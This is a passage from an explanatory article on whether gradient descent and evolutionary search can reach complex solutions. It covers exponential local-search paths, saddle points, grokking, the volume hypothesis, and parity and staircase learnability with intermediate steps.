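If a landscape has only one peak, and some small change improves the score from every other point, a local search cannot get stuck, but it can still take far too long to reach the peak.

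A case with three switches shows how. Give the eight possible settings these scores:

| Setting | 000 | 001 | 011 | 010 | 110 | 111 | 101 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Each setting in the table differs from the next by one switch, so every setting except the last has a better neighbour. A search that starts at 000 and always takes the smallest available improvement visits all eight settings in seven steps. Adding a fourth switch can extend the route to 15 steps. The search goes through the first eight settings, flips the new switch, and goes through them again in reverse order, and the score rises at every step. Each switch added this way doubles the number of settings visited, so n switches give a route of 2ⁿ − 1 steps. *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (2026) traces the doubling trick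 to the mathematicians Klee and Minty, and lists later constructions modelled on theirs.

A greedy search does very well here. From 000 it takes the largest improvement, flips the first switch, and lands on the peak in one step. But Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2025), in *Greed is slow on sparse graphs of oriented valued constraints*, built a landscape where greed is the slow method. It has n blocks of six switches in a chain, and no switch interacts with more than three others. A switch at the end of each block affects the next block. When the greedy search flips this switch in the first block, large gains become available further down the chain, and the search collects all of them before it returns to the smaller gain waiting in the first block. Later it flips the same switch back, which disturbs the rest of the chain again, and the search has to work through it a second time. If T(n)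 is the number of steps for n blocks, then

T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 7, which gives T(n) = 7(2ⁿ − 1)

The greedy search takes 7,161 steps with 60 switches and about 9 × 10³⁰ with 600. Many non-greedy local searches reach the same peak in a number of steps that grows at most as the square of the number of switches. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) describes simple landscapes on which every uphill route is exponentially long, so local search is slow there whichever improving steps it takes.

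Artem Kaznatcheev had earlier applied this kind of analysis to biology. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* explains that interactions between genes can make climbing so hard that the mountain effectively becomes a maze. On the hardest landscapes, no evolutionary process reaches even a local peak in a feasible time. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) similarly find that, on many landscapes, the time a population needs to find a new biological function grows exponentially with the length of the genetic sequence involved, even when selection favours movement in the right direction over a broad region.

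These results show that the optimistic argument is incomplete, because even if every step towards a planner could be an improvement, a search might not get there in time. They are much weaker evidence that evolution or training will fail. A population that never reaches a peak also never stops improving, which is why Kaznatcheev thinks that hard landscapes could explain how evolution stays open-ended. A powerful optimiser only has to be high enough on the landscape, not at a peak. The slow greedy climb also depends on a rather contrived set of rewards, in which the largest weights roughly double from one block to the next. And since humans did evolve, the landscape our ancestors climbed must have contained at least one route that was short enough.

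### The same picture from two different networks

Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments compared how often two kinds of search succeed. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) examines whether the two kinds produce different results when both succeed. It compares networks that each draw a single picture by taking in a pixel's position and returning its colour.

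One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed a visitor 15 pictures, the visitor chose favourites, and the site mutated the networks that generated them to make the next 15. Mutations could add neurons and connections as well as change existing ones. Visitors could also continue from pictures that others had published. Nobody set a target, but one line of descent produced a recognisable picture of a skull.

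The researchers then converted the Picbreeder network into an equivalent one with regular layers, replaced its parameters with random values, and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull. The resulting image looked identical to the original.

The two networks were very different inside. Each neuron's activity across all the pixels can be drawn as a picture, which shows how a network builds up its image layer by layer. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared early, and separate neurons dealt with features such as the mouth and the eyes. The trained network handled the two sides of the skull separately until the final layer. Changing a single parameter in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while similar changes in the trained network produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation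 a fractured entangled representation, because it splits one idea across several places and mixes it with others. They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple.

They suspect the order of discovery explains the difference. The skull's ancestors became symmetric long before any of them looked like a skull, so the skull inherited its symmetry. Gradient descent fitted a network directly to the finished picture, and nothing in that process favoured learning symmetry first.

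This is only weak evidence that evolution builds better systems than gradient descent. The networks are tiny, there are only three pictures, and Kumar and colleagues call it a toy domain. They also cite earlier work in which an evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets and ended up with bloated networks. This suggests that aiming at a fixed target matters more than the choice between mutation and gradients. Also, people chose which Picbreeder images to breed from. They like symmetry and can often tell which picture has potential, which gives them an advantage over blind selection.

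It is uncertain whether large models have the same fault. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 could do both. Kumar and colleagues accept that more examples may have taught the larger model a single method of adding, but suggest that the extra data might instead have hidden a patchwork that was still there. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) puts their idea in causal terms and helps to explain why ordinary tests cannot settle the matter. Two networks can fit all the observed data equally well and still give different predictions about what would happen if somebody intervened in the process behind the data. Kumar and colleagues expect the damage to be worst at the frontiers of knowledge, where data are scarce. If so, new discoveries by trained systems are a better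 test of their hypothesis than scores on familiar problems.

### Differences that change only the cost

Applying the existence proof from evolution to gradient descent assumes that the two searches are alike in the ways that matter. Some differences between them affect only how much computation the search takes. The most obvious is that gradient descent calculates improvements that mutation has to find by trial and error, so each improvement should take far less computation.

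People also direct AI training, unlike natural evolution, so some critics of the evolution analogy propose selective breeding as a closer comparison. A breeder decides which animals reproduce and what conditions they live in, and developers likewise decide what text a model reads and what behaviour they reward. The proposal is mostly about what goals training instils, but it also bears on how much search is needed. In Avida, rewarding all nine functions rather than only EQU was a breeder's choice, and it led to 23 successes instead of none. Good choices like this could avoid a great deal of blind search. But people can make them only where they know which steps to reward, and breeders have mostly reshaped animals that could already do a lot.

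In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes raises the more radical objection that people won't build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities) the way evolution built brains. Byrnes defines the analogy as having three parts: an automated outer search finds an inner algorithm, the outer search does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm is intelligent without further help from the outer search. Byrnes finds it plausible that AGI will involve two of these, but not all three.

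Part of the argument is that engineers who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics rather than running generations of automated search over wing designs, and that people invented the well-known learning algorithms themselves. Byrnes adds a reason to expect people to keep designing learning algorithms. Automated search has to run its candidates a huge number of times, so it suits algorithms that take little computation to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as programs that recognise trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, take a lot of computation to run and rest on a few fairly simple principles.

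Byrnes wrote this when GPT-3 was a leading language model, and conceded that GPT-3 learns, in a sense, as information passes through its layers, but doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for AGI. If the argument is right, then by designing the learning algorithm themselves, engineers can avoid most of the search that evolution needed, but this doesn't show that a blind search cannot produce a planner.

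### Differences that weaken the proof

Other differences make evolution's success a worse guide to what gradient descent can do. Evolution can change almost anything about an organism, including how many neurons it has and how they connect. Gradient descent normally adjusts the parameters of a network whose wiring engineers have fixed, so it cannot reach designs that the wiring rules out. It sometimes also misses designs that the wiring allows. Kumar and colleagues tried to train the skull network with its original, sparser wiring before they converted it into regular layers. All three attempts got stuck, even though a set of parameters that draws the skull was known to exist. Training went smoothly in the layered version, which has many more connections.

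Evolution also tolerates drops in fitness more readily than a strictly greedy search does, as the harmful mutations in Avida show. This only slightly weakens the proof for gradient descent as people use it, where noise and overshooting also let the loss rise for a while.

Natural selection adjusts genes, which shape how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. The brain then learns for a lifetime, but almost all of that learning is lost at death unless other people have picked it up. Gradient descent directly adjusts the parameters that hold a network's knowledge, and each step builds on what earlier steps learned. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that human abilities grew so suddenly because culture began to carry learning from one generation to the next, and that AI training has no comparable waste to eliminate. Some readers replied that AI systems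 might still improve abruptly once they understand enough to make much better use of what they have read.

That exchange is about the pace of progress, but the two levels also matter for the existence proof. Natural selection produced creatures that can learn, and learning and culture then produced engineers and scientists. Byrnes takes this into account by comparing the genome to the code that engineers write, a person's lifetime to the training run, and the adult to the trained network. In this comparison, evolution corresponds to the engineering team, so evolution's success is hardly any evidence about gradient descent.

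Hinton and Nowlan argued in a 1987 footnote that evolution's success is a good reason to believe its search space has useful slopes, but that this success doesn't show the slopes would be there without learning, which may have created some of them.

If training corresponds to a lifetime, then childhood is the better precedent. Gradual changes to the connections in one brain account for much of why an adult can plan a journey and a newborn can't. This suggests that many small adjustments, such as those made by gradient descent, can turn a system that doesn't plan into one that does. But the child starts with a learning algorithm that evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years, and can also ignore lessons that are still too hard and go back over ideas that don't fit together. How well the precedent applies to gradient descent depends on how much of this engineers can build in or training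 can produce on its own.

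## Does gradient descent get stuck in large neural networks?

Gradient descent can get stuck in a neural network, as it did in the skull network with its original wiring. This seldom happens in large networks, but the curve with two valleys doesn't show why, because a search on a curve can only go left or right. It gets stuck at any point where the loss rises on both sides. In a network with a billion parameters, the search gets stuck only where the loss rises in every direction, and there are a billion independent directions in which the loss might fall.

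### Why most flat points have a way down

A point where every slope is zero is a saddle if the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, as the ground does in the middle of a mountain pass. As a toy model, suppose a coin toss decides whether the loss curves up or down along each of n independent directions at a flat point. The chance that it curves up along all n is 2^(−n), which is one in four for two directions, about one in a million for 20, and about one in 10³⁰ for 100.

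This gives the share of flat points that are traps, not the number of traps, and a landscape with more dimensions may also have many more flat points. Coin tosses are also a bad model of the lowest parts of a landscape, because they imply that almost no flat point is a valley, however low it lies.

Theorists have known since 1989 that in one simple kind of network, the loss has saddles, but every valley is as low as the lowest. In 2007 Alan Bray and David Dean calculated that in random landscapes with many dimensions, flat points with a high loss have many downward directions. The fraction of directions that lead down shrinks as the loss falls, so nearly all the flat points with no way down have a loss close to the lowest possible.

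Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, tested whether neural networks follow the same pattern. They trained a small network on shrunken images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). They located flat points at many loss values and measured the curvature around each. Flat points with higher loss had a larger fraction of directions that curved downward, as the theory predicted. The match wasn't exact, and a great many directions were almost level.

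Saddles can still slow a search down. Take a network with two parameters that multiplies its input by a and then by b, and that should return 1 when the input is 1. Its loss is

L(a, b) = (ab − 1)²

At a = b = 0 both slopes are zero and the loss is 1. Raising both parameters lowers the loss, while raising one and lowering the other increases it, so this point is a saddle. Gradient descent that starts exactly there never leaves. If it starts at a = b = 0.001 with a step size of 0.05, the first 50 steps reduce the loss only from 1.00 to 0.97, but the next 30 reduce it to about 0.02. Anyone who stopped it after 50 steps would have wrongly concluded that it was stuck. Dauphin and colleagues thought that this mistake was common, and that saddles hindered training more than bad valleys did.

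### Networks with more parameters than they need

A network is over-parameterised if it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that gradient descent can easily bring such networks to zero training error. Their network classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, even when it was trained on random labels, which left no rule to learn (Peleg and Hein, 2024, *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*).

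Extra parameters help because they give the search more ways to satisfy the same conditions. The two-parameter network has only one condition to meet, ab = 1, so its solutions form a curve instead of a single point. A search could follow this curve from (2, ½) to (½, 2) with zero loss all the way. These two solutions can look like separate valleys because the loss rises to 0.32 halfway along the straight line between them.

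The solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are separate because any path between them must pass through a point where a or b is zero and the loss is 1. Adding a second pair of parameters changes the condition to a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 1. Starting from a₁ = b₁ = 1, the product a₂b₂ can rise gradually from 0 to 1 as a₁ and b₁ shrink to zero. Then a₁ and b₁ can move to −1 as a₂b₂ falls back to 0. The loss stays at zero throughout, so the extra parameters connect the two solutions.

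Around 2018, several research teams found something similar in real networks. When they trained the same design from different random starting values, the loss was high on the straight line between the trained networks, but they could construct curved paths along which it stayed low. So it matters less which valley a search enters first. The finding doesn't mean that gradient descent follows these paths, or that the solutions on them behave alike on new data.

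In *No Wrong Turns*, Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues tested whether each training step points towards the place where training ends. They trained each network twice in exactly the same way, first to find the endpoint and then to compare every step with the direction of that endpoint. On CIFAR-10, almost every step pointed at least slightly towards the endpoint. The alignment was very weak, with a cosine mostly between 0.0075 and 0.02 (a cosine of 0.01 means an angle of 89.4 degrees), but it was very steady, and the same pattern appeared in a larger image task and a small language model. They advise caution because the endpoint depends on the steps, and even the steps of a random walk point slightly towards wherever the walk ends.

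Not every neural network is easy to train. In the worst case, no known algorithm can find the best parameters efficiently. The forum post *thoughts on loss landscapes and why deep learning works* argues that modern networks are trainable because researchers have spent years adjusting their designs until training worked. The evidence from successful networks therefore comes only from designs that people chose to keep.

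### Are the steps really greedy?

The argument against greedy search assumes that the outer search keeps a small change only if it pays at once. Actual training breaks this rule in several ways, one of which is the noise that comes from estimating the gradient on small batches. Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, describe a landscape shaped like a valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. Their simplest example has the loss

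L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²)

At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the search is almost on the valley floor, but the slope is 10 across the valley and only 0.5 along it. A little noise that nudges the search up a wall is enough to make the gradient point almost entirely across the valley.

They then split each update to some small networks into a part along the few steepest directions and a part along the rest. The loss stopped falling when they kept only the steep part, which was most of the update, but training worked as well as before when they removed it. So the direction of steepest descent, which a greedy search should follow, contributed almost nothing to progress in these experiments.

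Most developers also use momentum, which combines the current gradient with earlier ones. One version is

new memory = 0.9 × old memory + gradient

new parameters = old parameters − step size × new memory

With momentum, gradients that point back and forth across a valley tend to cancel, while those along its floor add up. Momentum can also carry a search over a ridge. On the curve with two valleys, plain gradient descent from x = 2 with a step size of 0.005 settled in the worse valley. With momentum and the same start and step size, the search climbs in two steps from x = 0.92, where the loss is 27.1, to x = −0.04, just past the ridge, where the loss is 32.0. It then descends to the better valley at x = −2. The search reaches the better valley by luck, since momentum depends only on past gradients and could equally carry a search out of a good valley.

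Large steps also raise the loss for a while, in a regime called the edge of stability. In a direction where the loss has curvature λ, each step of size η multiplies the distance from the valley floor by 1 − ηλ. If η is 0.01, a curvature of 150 gives a factor of −0.5, so the search crosses the floor each time but gets closer. A curvature of 210 gives −1.1, so the swings grow. The boundary between the two is at 2/η, here 200. Cohen and colleagues found that the curvature hovered around this boundary during training. When they reduced the step size partway through, the curvature rose again until it reached the new, higher boundary. The step size therefore works like a constraint that keeps the search out of regions where the curvature is too high, although the loss doesn't include this constraint.

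Theorists can partly explain this behaviour. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) gives equations for the average path of an oscillating search. The equations accurately predict the long-run training of small networks, but become less accurate as the step size grows. It is less clear why the curvature rises. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), theorists have proved only in simplified models that it does.

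Most of this evidence came from small networks until Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined more than 100 training runs of language models with up to 787 million parameters. They took snapshots during each run and simulated training on a simplified landscape with the same slopes and curvatures. At many snapshots, training was at the edge of stability, meaning that the step size was close to the largest that would be stable on the simplified landscape. Training left the edge when the step size became small enough, as it often does late in a run, or when the batches were small. Bigger overshoots were not always better, since steps far above the best size made the final loss worse.

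Cai and colleagues also found directions of downward curvature throughout training, though this curvature was usually less than a tenth as strong as the sharpest upward curvature. The models were therefore not at local minima, which fits the older work on saddles.

Noise, momentum and large steps can all help training get past shallow local minima, but none of them involves predicting where a series of steps will lead. They would be little help on a problem like a combination lock that gives no feedback until the whole combination is correct.

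### Hidden progress before a jump

A network can also look stuck when it isn't, because the score people watch is not the loss that training reduces. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues described an extreme case, which they called grokking. They trained small networks on tasks such as addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. A network could soon answer all its training questions but did little better than chance on new ones. Its accuracy on new questions stayed flat for a long time, then jumped.

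Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what happens during the plateau. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, summarises their results. The network first memorises the answers. Meanwhile, it gradually builds a second mechanism that treats numbers as angles on a circle and adds them with trigonometric identities. Test accuracy jumps when this mechanism is complete and the network loses the memorised answers.

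To track the second mechanism as it grew, Nanda and colleagues separated the part of the network's output that follows the correct rule from the rest. They measured that part's error on new questions and how well the rest answered the training questions. These measures change steadily while test accuracy stays flat.

Training can favour the second mechanism if developers use weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. Vikrant Varma and colleagues argued in 2023 that the general rule gives equally confident answers with smaller parameters than memorising does, so the penalty favours the rule even after every training answer is right. They predicted that a network that had learned the rule would go back to memorising if its training continued on too few examples, and this happened. Weight decay cannot fully explain grokking, because *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*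 (2026) analyses a simple setting in which grokking occurs without it. In that setting, the delay depends on the starting values, the strength of the useful signal and the amount of data.

Grokking matters to the dispute because a flat test score can make it look as if training gets no feedback until it finds the whole solution. In these networks the ability appeared suddenly, but the mechanism behind it developed through many small changes that improved the training objective. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a similar effect in tasks where the answer depends on whether a count is odd or even. Training can pick up many weak signals about the rule before accuracy visibly improves, although for some functions the gradient contains almost no signal.

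This is not much use for predicting the next jump, because researchers usually design a measure of hidden progress after they have understood the finished mechanism, and then apply it to earlier snapshots. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) offers measures that need no such knowledge of the task, but they reveal less about what the network has learned. If an AI system shows no sign of being able to plan, researchers cannot tell from the flat score alone whether the ability is growing or absent.

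### How much does the search method matter?

One way to find out what gradient descent contributes is to replace it with random guessing. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, by Chiang, Ni and colleagues, does this with a method called guess and check, which repeatedly sets all the parameters at random until the network classifies every training image correctly. They used a network with more than 10,000 parameters to tell two classes of images apart, with between 2 and 32 training images. A network of this size can get every training image right and 10,000 test images wrong, as noted in the slides for their talk *Loss landscape is all you need*. Yet the networks found by guessing did about as well on new images as trained networks with a similar training loss.

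They proposed the volume hypothesis to explain this. Among parameter settings that fit the training data, those that also work on new data may occupy a much larger volume, so almost any search would tend to land on one. In high dimensions, small differences in width produce enormous differences in volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that a valley twice as wide along each of N parameters has 2^N times the volume.

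Peleg and Hein found a flaw in the comparison. Chiang and colleagues had used starting values so large that gradient descent nearly stopped as soon as it had fitted the training images. In a test with 16 images of zeros and sevens, guessed networks averaged 82.8% on new images and trained networks 83.6%. With better starting values, the trained networks reached 96.3%, while guessing did no better. Making the networks wider also helped gradient descent but not guessing.

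The amount of data may explain some of the disagreement. Guessing becomes hopeless with more images, because a random set of answers for 600 images in ten classes is right with probability 10^(−600). Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, therefore used a random walk that changes a few parameters at a time and steers away from results it has already seen often. This let them estimate how the typical network that fits the data performs, without having to draw one by chance. They compared it with gradient descent on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, using networks whose parameters can only be +1 or −1. For a network with about 76,000 parameters, the accuracies on new images were:

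| Training images | Digits, typical network | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, typical network | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap generally shrank as the data grew, though not in every design Pakman and colleagues tried, and it was still substantial at 600 images. They also describe another group's experiments with more data, in which typical networks often matched or beat carefully trained ones. Sampled networks may even be more robust. In *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy at clock arithmetic after memorising some noisy new data, while trained networks fell to about 75%.

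If these results extend to large networks, the data and the network's design determine much of what the network learns, and the greediness of the search matters less than the doubters think. The choice of method would still make some difference, since Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove that, for one class of networks, different versions of gradient descent favour different solutions among those that fit the data. The method also makes an enormous difference to computing time. Gradient descent can fit 600 images in moments, which nobody could ever do by blind guessing.

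Randomly guessing changes to a model's parameters works surprisingly well once gradient descent has trained the model. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) started from already-trained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They created up to 5,000 copies of a model, randomly changed all of each copy's parameters slightly, kept the 50 copies that scored best on a task, and combined their answers by vote. With the same amount of training computation, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods, which repeatedly adjust a model to make its successful answers more likely.

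The comparison somewhat favours guessing, because the other methods also improve when they can vote over 50 answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, the guessed models made 19% of the answers correct only by putting them in the required format, and another 12% by correcting a wrong answer. Guessing achieved almost nothing when Gan and Isola started from an untrained network, and it didn't help a very small trained one. They also leave open whether guessing can teach a model dramatically new skills. Good solutions were common near a well-trained large model, but reaching that model took a structured search.

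### What low training error leaves open

Together, these results make it unlikely that bad valleys will stop large networks from becoming powerful optimisers. But they concern how well gradient descent reduces the loss that developers give it, and a low loss is useful only to the extent that the objective is. The network that fitted random labels reached zero training error without learning anything that would help it classify a new image. In the mazes, searching more effectively for robots that finished close to the goal would have found more robots in dead ends.

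Good results on new data do not remove the problem, because researchers usually draw the test examples from the same source as the training examples. For example, if a network perfectly predicted the moves of weak chess players, even in new games, and played the moves it predicted, it would still play weak chess.

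## Which tasks are provably hard for gradient descent, and what makes them learnable?

For some objectives, the gradient contains almost no information about the solution, however large the network is. The standard example is parity. Each string of bits is labelled 1 if the same secret set of positions holds an odd number of ones, and 0 if it holds an even number. The learner sees random strings with their labels and has to predict the labels of new strings.

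Suppose the answer depends on bits 1, 2 and 3. One guesser knows only that bit 1 matters, and another knows that bits 1 and 2 matter.

| Bits 1, 2 and 3 | Correct answer | Guess from bit 1 | Guess from bits 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both guessers are right four times out of eight, which is no better than tossing a coin. The third bit reverses the answer half the time, so what the second guesser knows doesn't help. Parity is the silent lock as a learning problem, and mathematicians have used it to prove theorems about what gradient descent cannot do.

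### How little the gradient reveals

If we write each 0 bit as +1 and each 1 bit as −1, the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3 is the product x₁x₂x₃. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved a limit on how much information the gradient can carry about such a target.

Let h(x) be the correct answer for string x, and p(x) the network's output. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is

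average of p(x)∇p(x) − average of h(x)∇p(x)

Only the second average depends on the target. It measures how strongly the correct answers correlate with ∇p(x), the change in the network's output when each parameter moves slightly. Over random strings, any two different parities have a correlation of zero. A single function can have only a limited total correlation with a set of functions that are uncorrelated with one another, so the more possible targets there are, the less is left for each. This gives the bound

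variance of the gradient ≤ G² / |H|

The variance is the average squared distance between the gradient for each target and the mean gradient over all targets. |H| is the number of possible targets, and G² is an upper bound on the average squared length of ∇p(x). A string of d bits has 2^d possible subsets, about a billion for 30 bits and 10³⁰ for 100. The gradient is therefore almost the same whichever subset is correct, and tiny errors in calculating it can hide the difference.

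The bound holds for every network design and every parameter setting. In an experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used a network large enough to represent any parity. It learned parity on short strings, but at around 30 bits it did no better than chance in a reasonable time. They didn't think bad valleys or saddles explained the failure. The reassuring evidence about valleys in large networks therefore doesn't help with parity, because the slopes there contain no information about the target.

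The number of relevant bits matters as much as the length of the string. There are only 4,060 ways to choose 3 bits from 30, but about 155 million ways to choose 15. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, 2022) reports that various networks do learn parities of a few bits, in roughly n^O(k) steps for k relevant bits out of n. Accuracy jumps after a period of hidden progress, as in grokking.

### Learning from averages

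Michael Kearns's statistical query model explains why parity is hard for more than one kind of network. In this model, a learner can estimate statistical properties of the examples but cannot see the examples themselves (Feldman, 2010, *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*). For instance, the learner could ask how often bit 4 matches the answer and would receive a number accurate to within some tolerance. A gradient averaged over a very large batch is a list of such numbers. Kearns showed that these learners cannot learn parity efficiently, because nearly every average is the same whichever subset of bits is correct.

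A learner that can look at individual examples can solve parity with school algebra. With three bits, s₁, s₂ and s₃ are 1 for the bits that count towards the parity and 0 for the others, and addition is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0.

- The string 110 has the answer 1, so s₁ + s₂ = 1.
- The string 010 has the answer 0, so s₂ = 0, and therefore s₁ = 1.
- The string 011 has the answer 1, so s₂ + s₃ = 1, and therefore s₃ = 1.

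The parity depends on bits 1 and 3. For d bits, this method needs roughly d examples and d³ calculation steps, so a computer can easily handle 100 bits, even though parity is hard for gradient descent in the usual setup.

The advantage disappears if some of the answers are wrong, because one false equation corrupts the rest. According to *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), the best known algorithm for noisy parities with many relevant bits takes 2^O(d/log d) steps, which is only slightly better than exponential. Failure on these parities is therefore little evidence of a weakness specific to gradient descent, since nobody knows an efficient method.

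### Staircases

Adding simpler terms to a parity can make it learnable. Compare these two targets, where the bits are again +1 or −1:

x₁x₂x₃

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The first target averages zero whether x₁ is +1 or −1, so x₁ alone doesn't help predict it. The second averages +1 when x₁ is +1 and −1 when x₁ is −1, so a network can reduce its error at once by responding to x₁. Once some of its neurons respond to x₁, changing their weights on x₂ alters the output in a way that correlates with x₁x₂, so gradient descent can start to learn the second term. It can then learn the third term in the same way.

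Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, tested this with strings of 30 bits. One target was the product of ten of the bits, and the other was a ten-step staircase that started with one bit and ended with the same product. They trained the same five-layer network on each target with the same settings. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly but made no real progress on the product alone. During training, it learned the staircase's terms in order, from shortest to longest.

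Counting the candidates suggests why. There are about 30 million ways to choose ten bits from 30, but a learner that finds the bits one at a time has at most 255 candidates to consider, with 30 for the first bit, 29 for the second and so on.

Each term is a stepping stone, an intermediate result that is rewarded itself and brings a harder result within reach, so greed isn't an obstacle here. The rewards for simpler functions in Avida had the same effect. Abbe and colleagues also proved that a method that trains one layer at a time can learn staircase functions efficiently, and they describe the network as building complex features by "greedily combining lower-level features".

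Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) later studied how large the steps can be in *The merged-staircase property*, using two-layer networks and targets that depend on a small, fixed number of the d bits. They showed that training can succeed with a number of examples proportional to d only if the target's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ meets this condition, but x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ does not, because its second term adds two bits. The condition is also sufficient, except in rare cases such as some highly symmetrical targets.

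Larger gaps slow training down without making it impossible. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define a target's leap as the largest number of new bits that a term adds, when the terms are in the best possible order. They conjecture that the number of training steps grows roughly as

d^(leap − 1), or d if that is larger

With 100 bits, a product of six bits has a leap of six and takes on the order of 100⁵, or 10 billion, steps to learn. Adding a term that multiplies three of those bits reduces the leap to three and the number of steps to around 100², or 10,000. A version of the conjecture has been proved for normally distributed inputs, two-layer networks and a modified form of SGD. In an experiment with several leaps, the error stayed flat until the network learned the next group of bits, then dropped.

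These rules are unreliable for targets that depend on very many bits. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) gives a target that contains each of d bits as a separate term, plus the product of half of them. The product adds no new bits, so the target passes the merged-staircase test. But learning the target is essentially as hard as learning the parity of an unknown half of the bits, because every bit has its own term, and learning those terms doesn't reveal which bits are in the product.

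### An eight-bit parity, one pair at a time

A network can learn to write down the steps before its final answer, as language models do in a chain of thought. Suppose that only eight bits of each 16-bit string affect the answer, and that in one string their values are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1. The network can combine them in pairs, writing 0 if the two values match and 1 if they differ.

| Round | Comparisons | Results written down |
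|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0; 1 and 1; 0 and 1; 1 and 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1 and 0; 1 and 0 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | 0 |

The final 0 is correct, since the eight bits contain six ones. A network trained only on final answers has to find the right subset of eight bits among 12,870 possible subsets. If the training data also contain the seven intermediate results, the network has to find the right pair at each step, from at most 231. Knowing one bit of a pair still gives no advantage, but there are few enough pairs for the gradient to show which is correct.

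Several groups have proved theorems about this. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) studied how a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, learns the parity of an unknown half of d bits. If the network is given the intermediate results, the number of updates it needs grows only polynomially with d (as some fixed power of d). Without them, full gradient descent needs exponentially many updates. They found the same gap in an experiment with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The transformer learned the task easily with intermediate results, but without them it had learned nothing about 32-bit strings after more than two million steps.

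Wies and colleagues then extended the positive result to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Such a function can be broken down into simple logic operations, and a network can learn it efficiently if the training data include the result of every operation. If standard cryptography is secure, some of these functions cannot be learned by any efficient algorithm without intermediate results. The theorem is very general, but supplying every intermediate result comes close to supplying the algorithm. They leave open whether a few intermediate results would be enough.

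Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single, very large update if it sees the correct earlier steps while it learns each new one. Their experiments used smaller updates and 64-bit strings, with the parity depending on 32 of the bits.

| What training used | Result |
|---|---|
| Final answers only | No progress |
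| Intermediate results, with the network building on its own earlier steps | Error on the steps fell, but final answers stayed at chance |
| Intermediate results, with correct earlier steps supplied | Solved |
| Intermediate results, with later steps switched off until earlier ones worked | Solved |

As the second row shows, an early mistake in a long chain spoils everything after it, so a network can get better at many of the steps without getting the answer right more often.

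For this theorem, Kim and Suzuki also gave the transformer a built-in operation for combining two bits, so training only had to find which two positions to combine at each step. Their negative theorem assumes that the small errors in the gradient are as unhelpful as possible, but ordinary rounding errors may not be.

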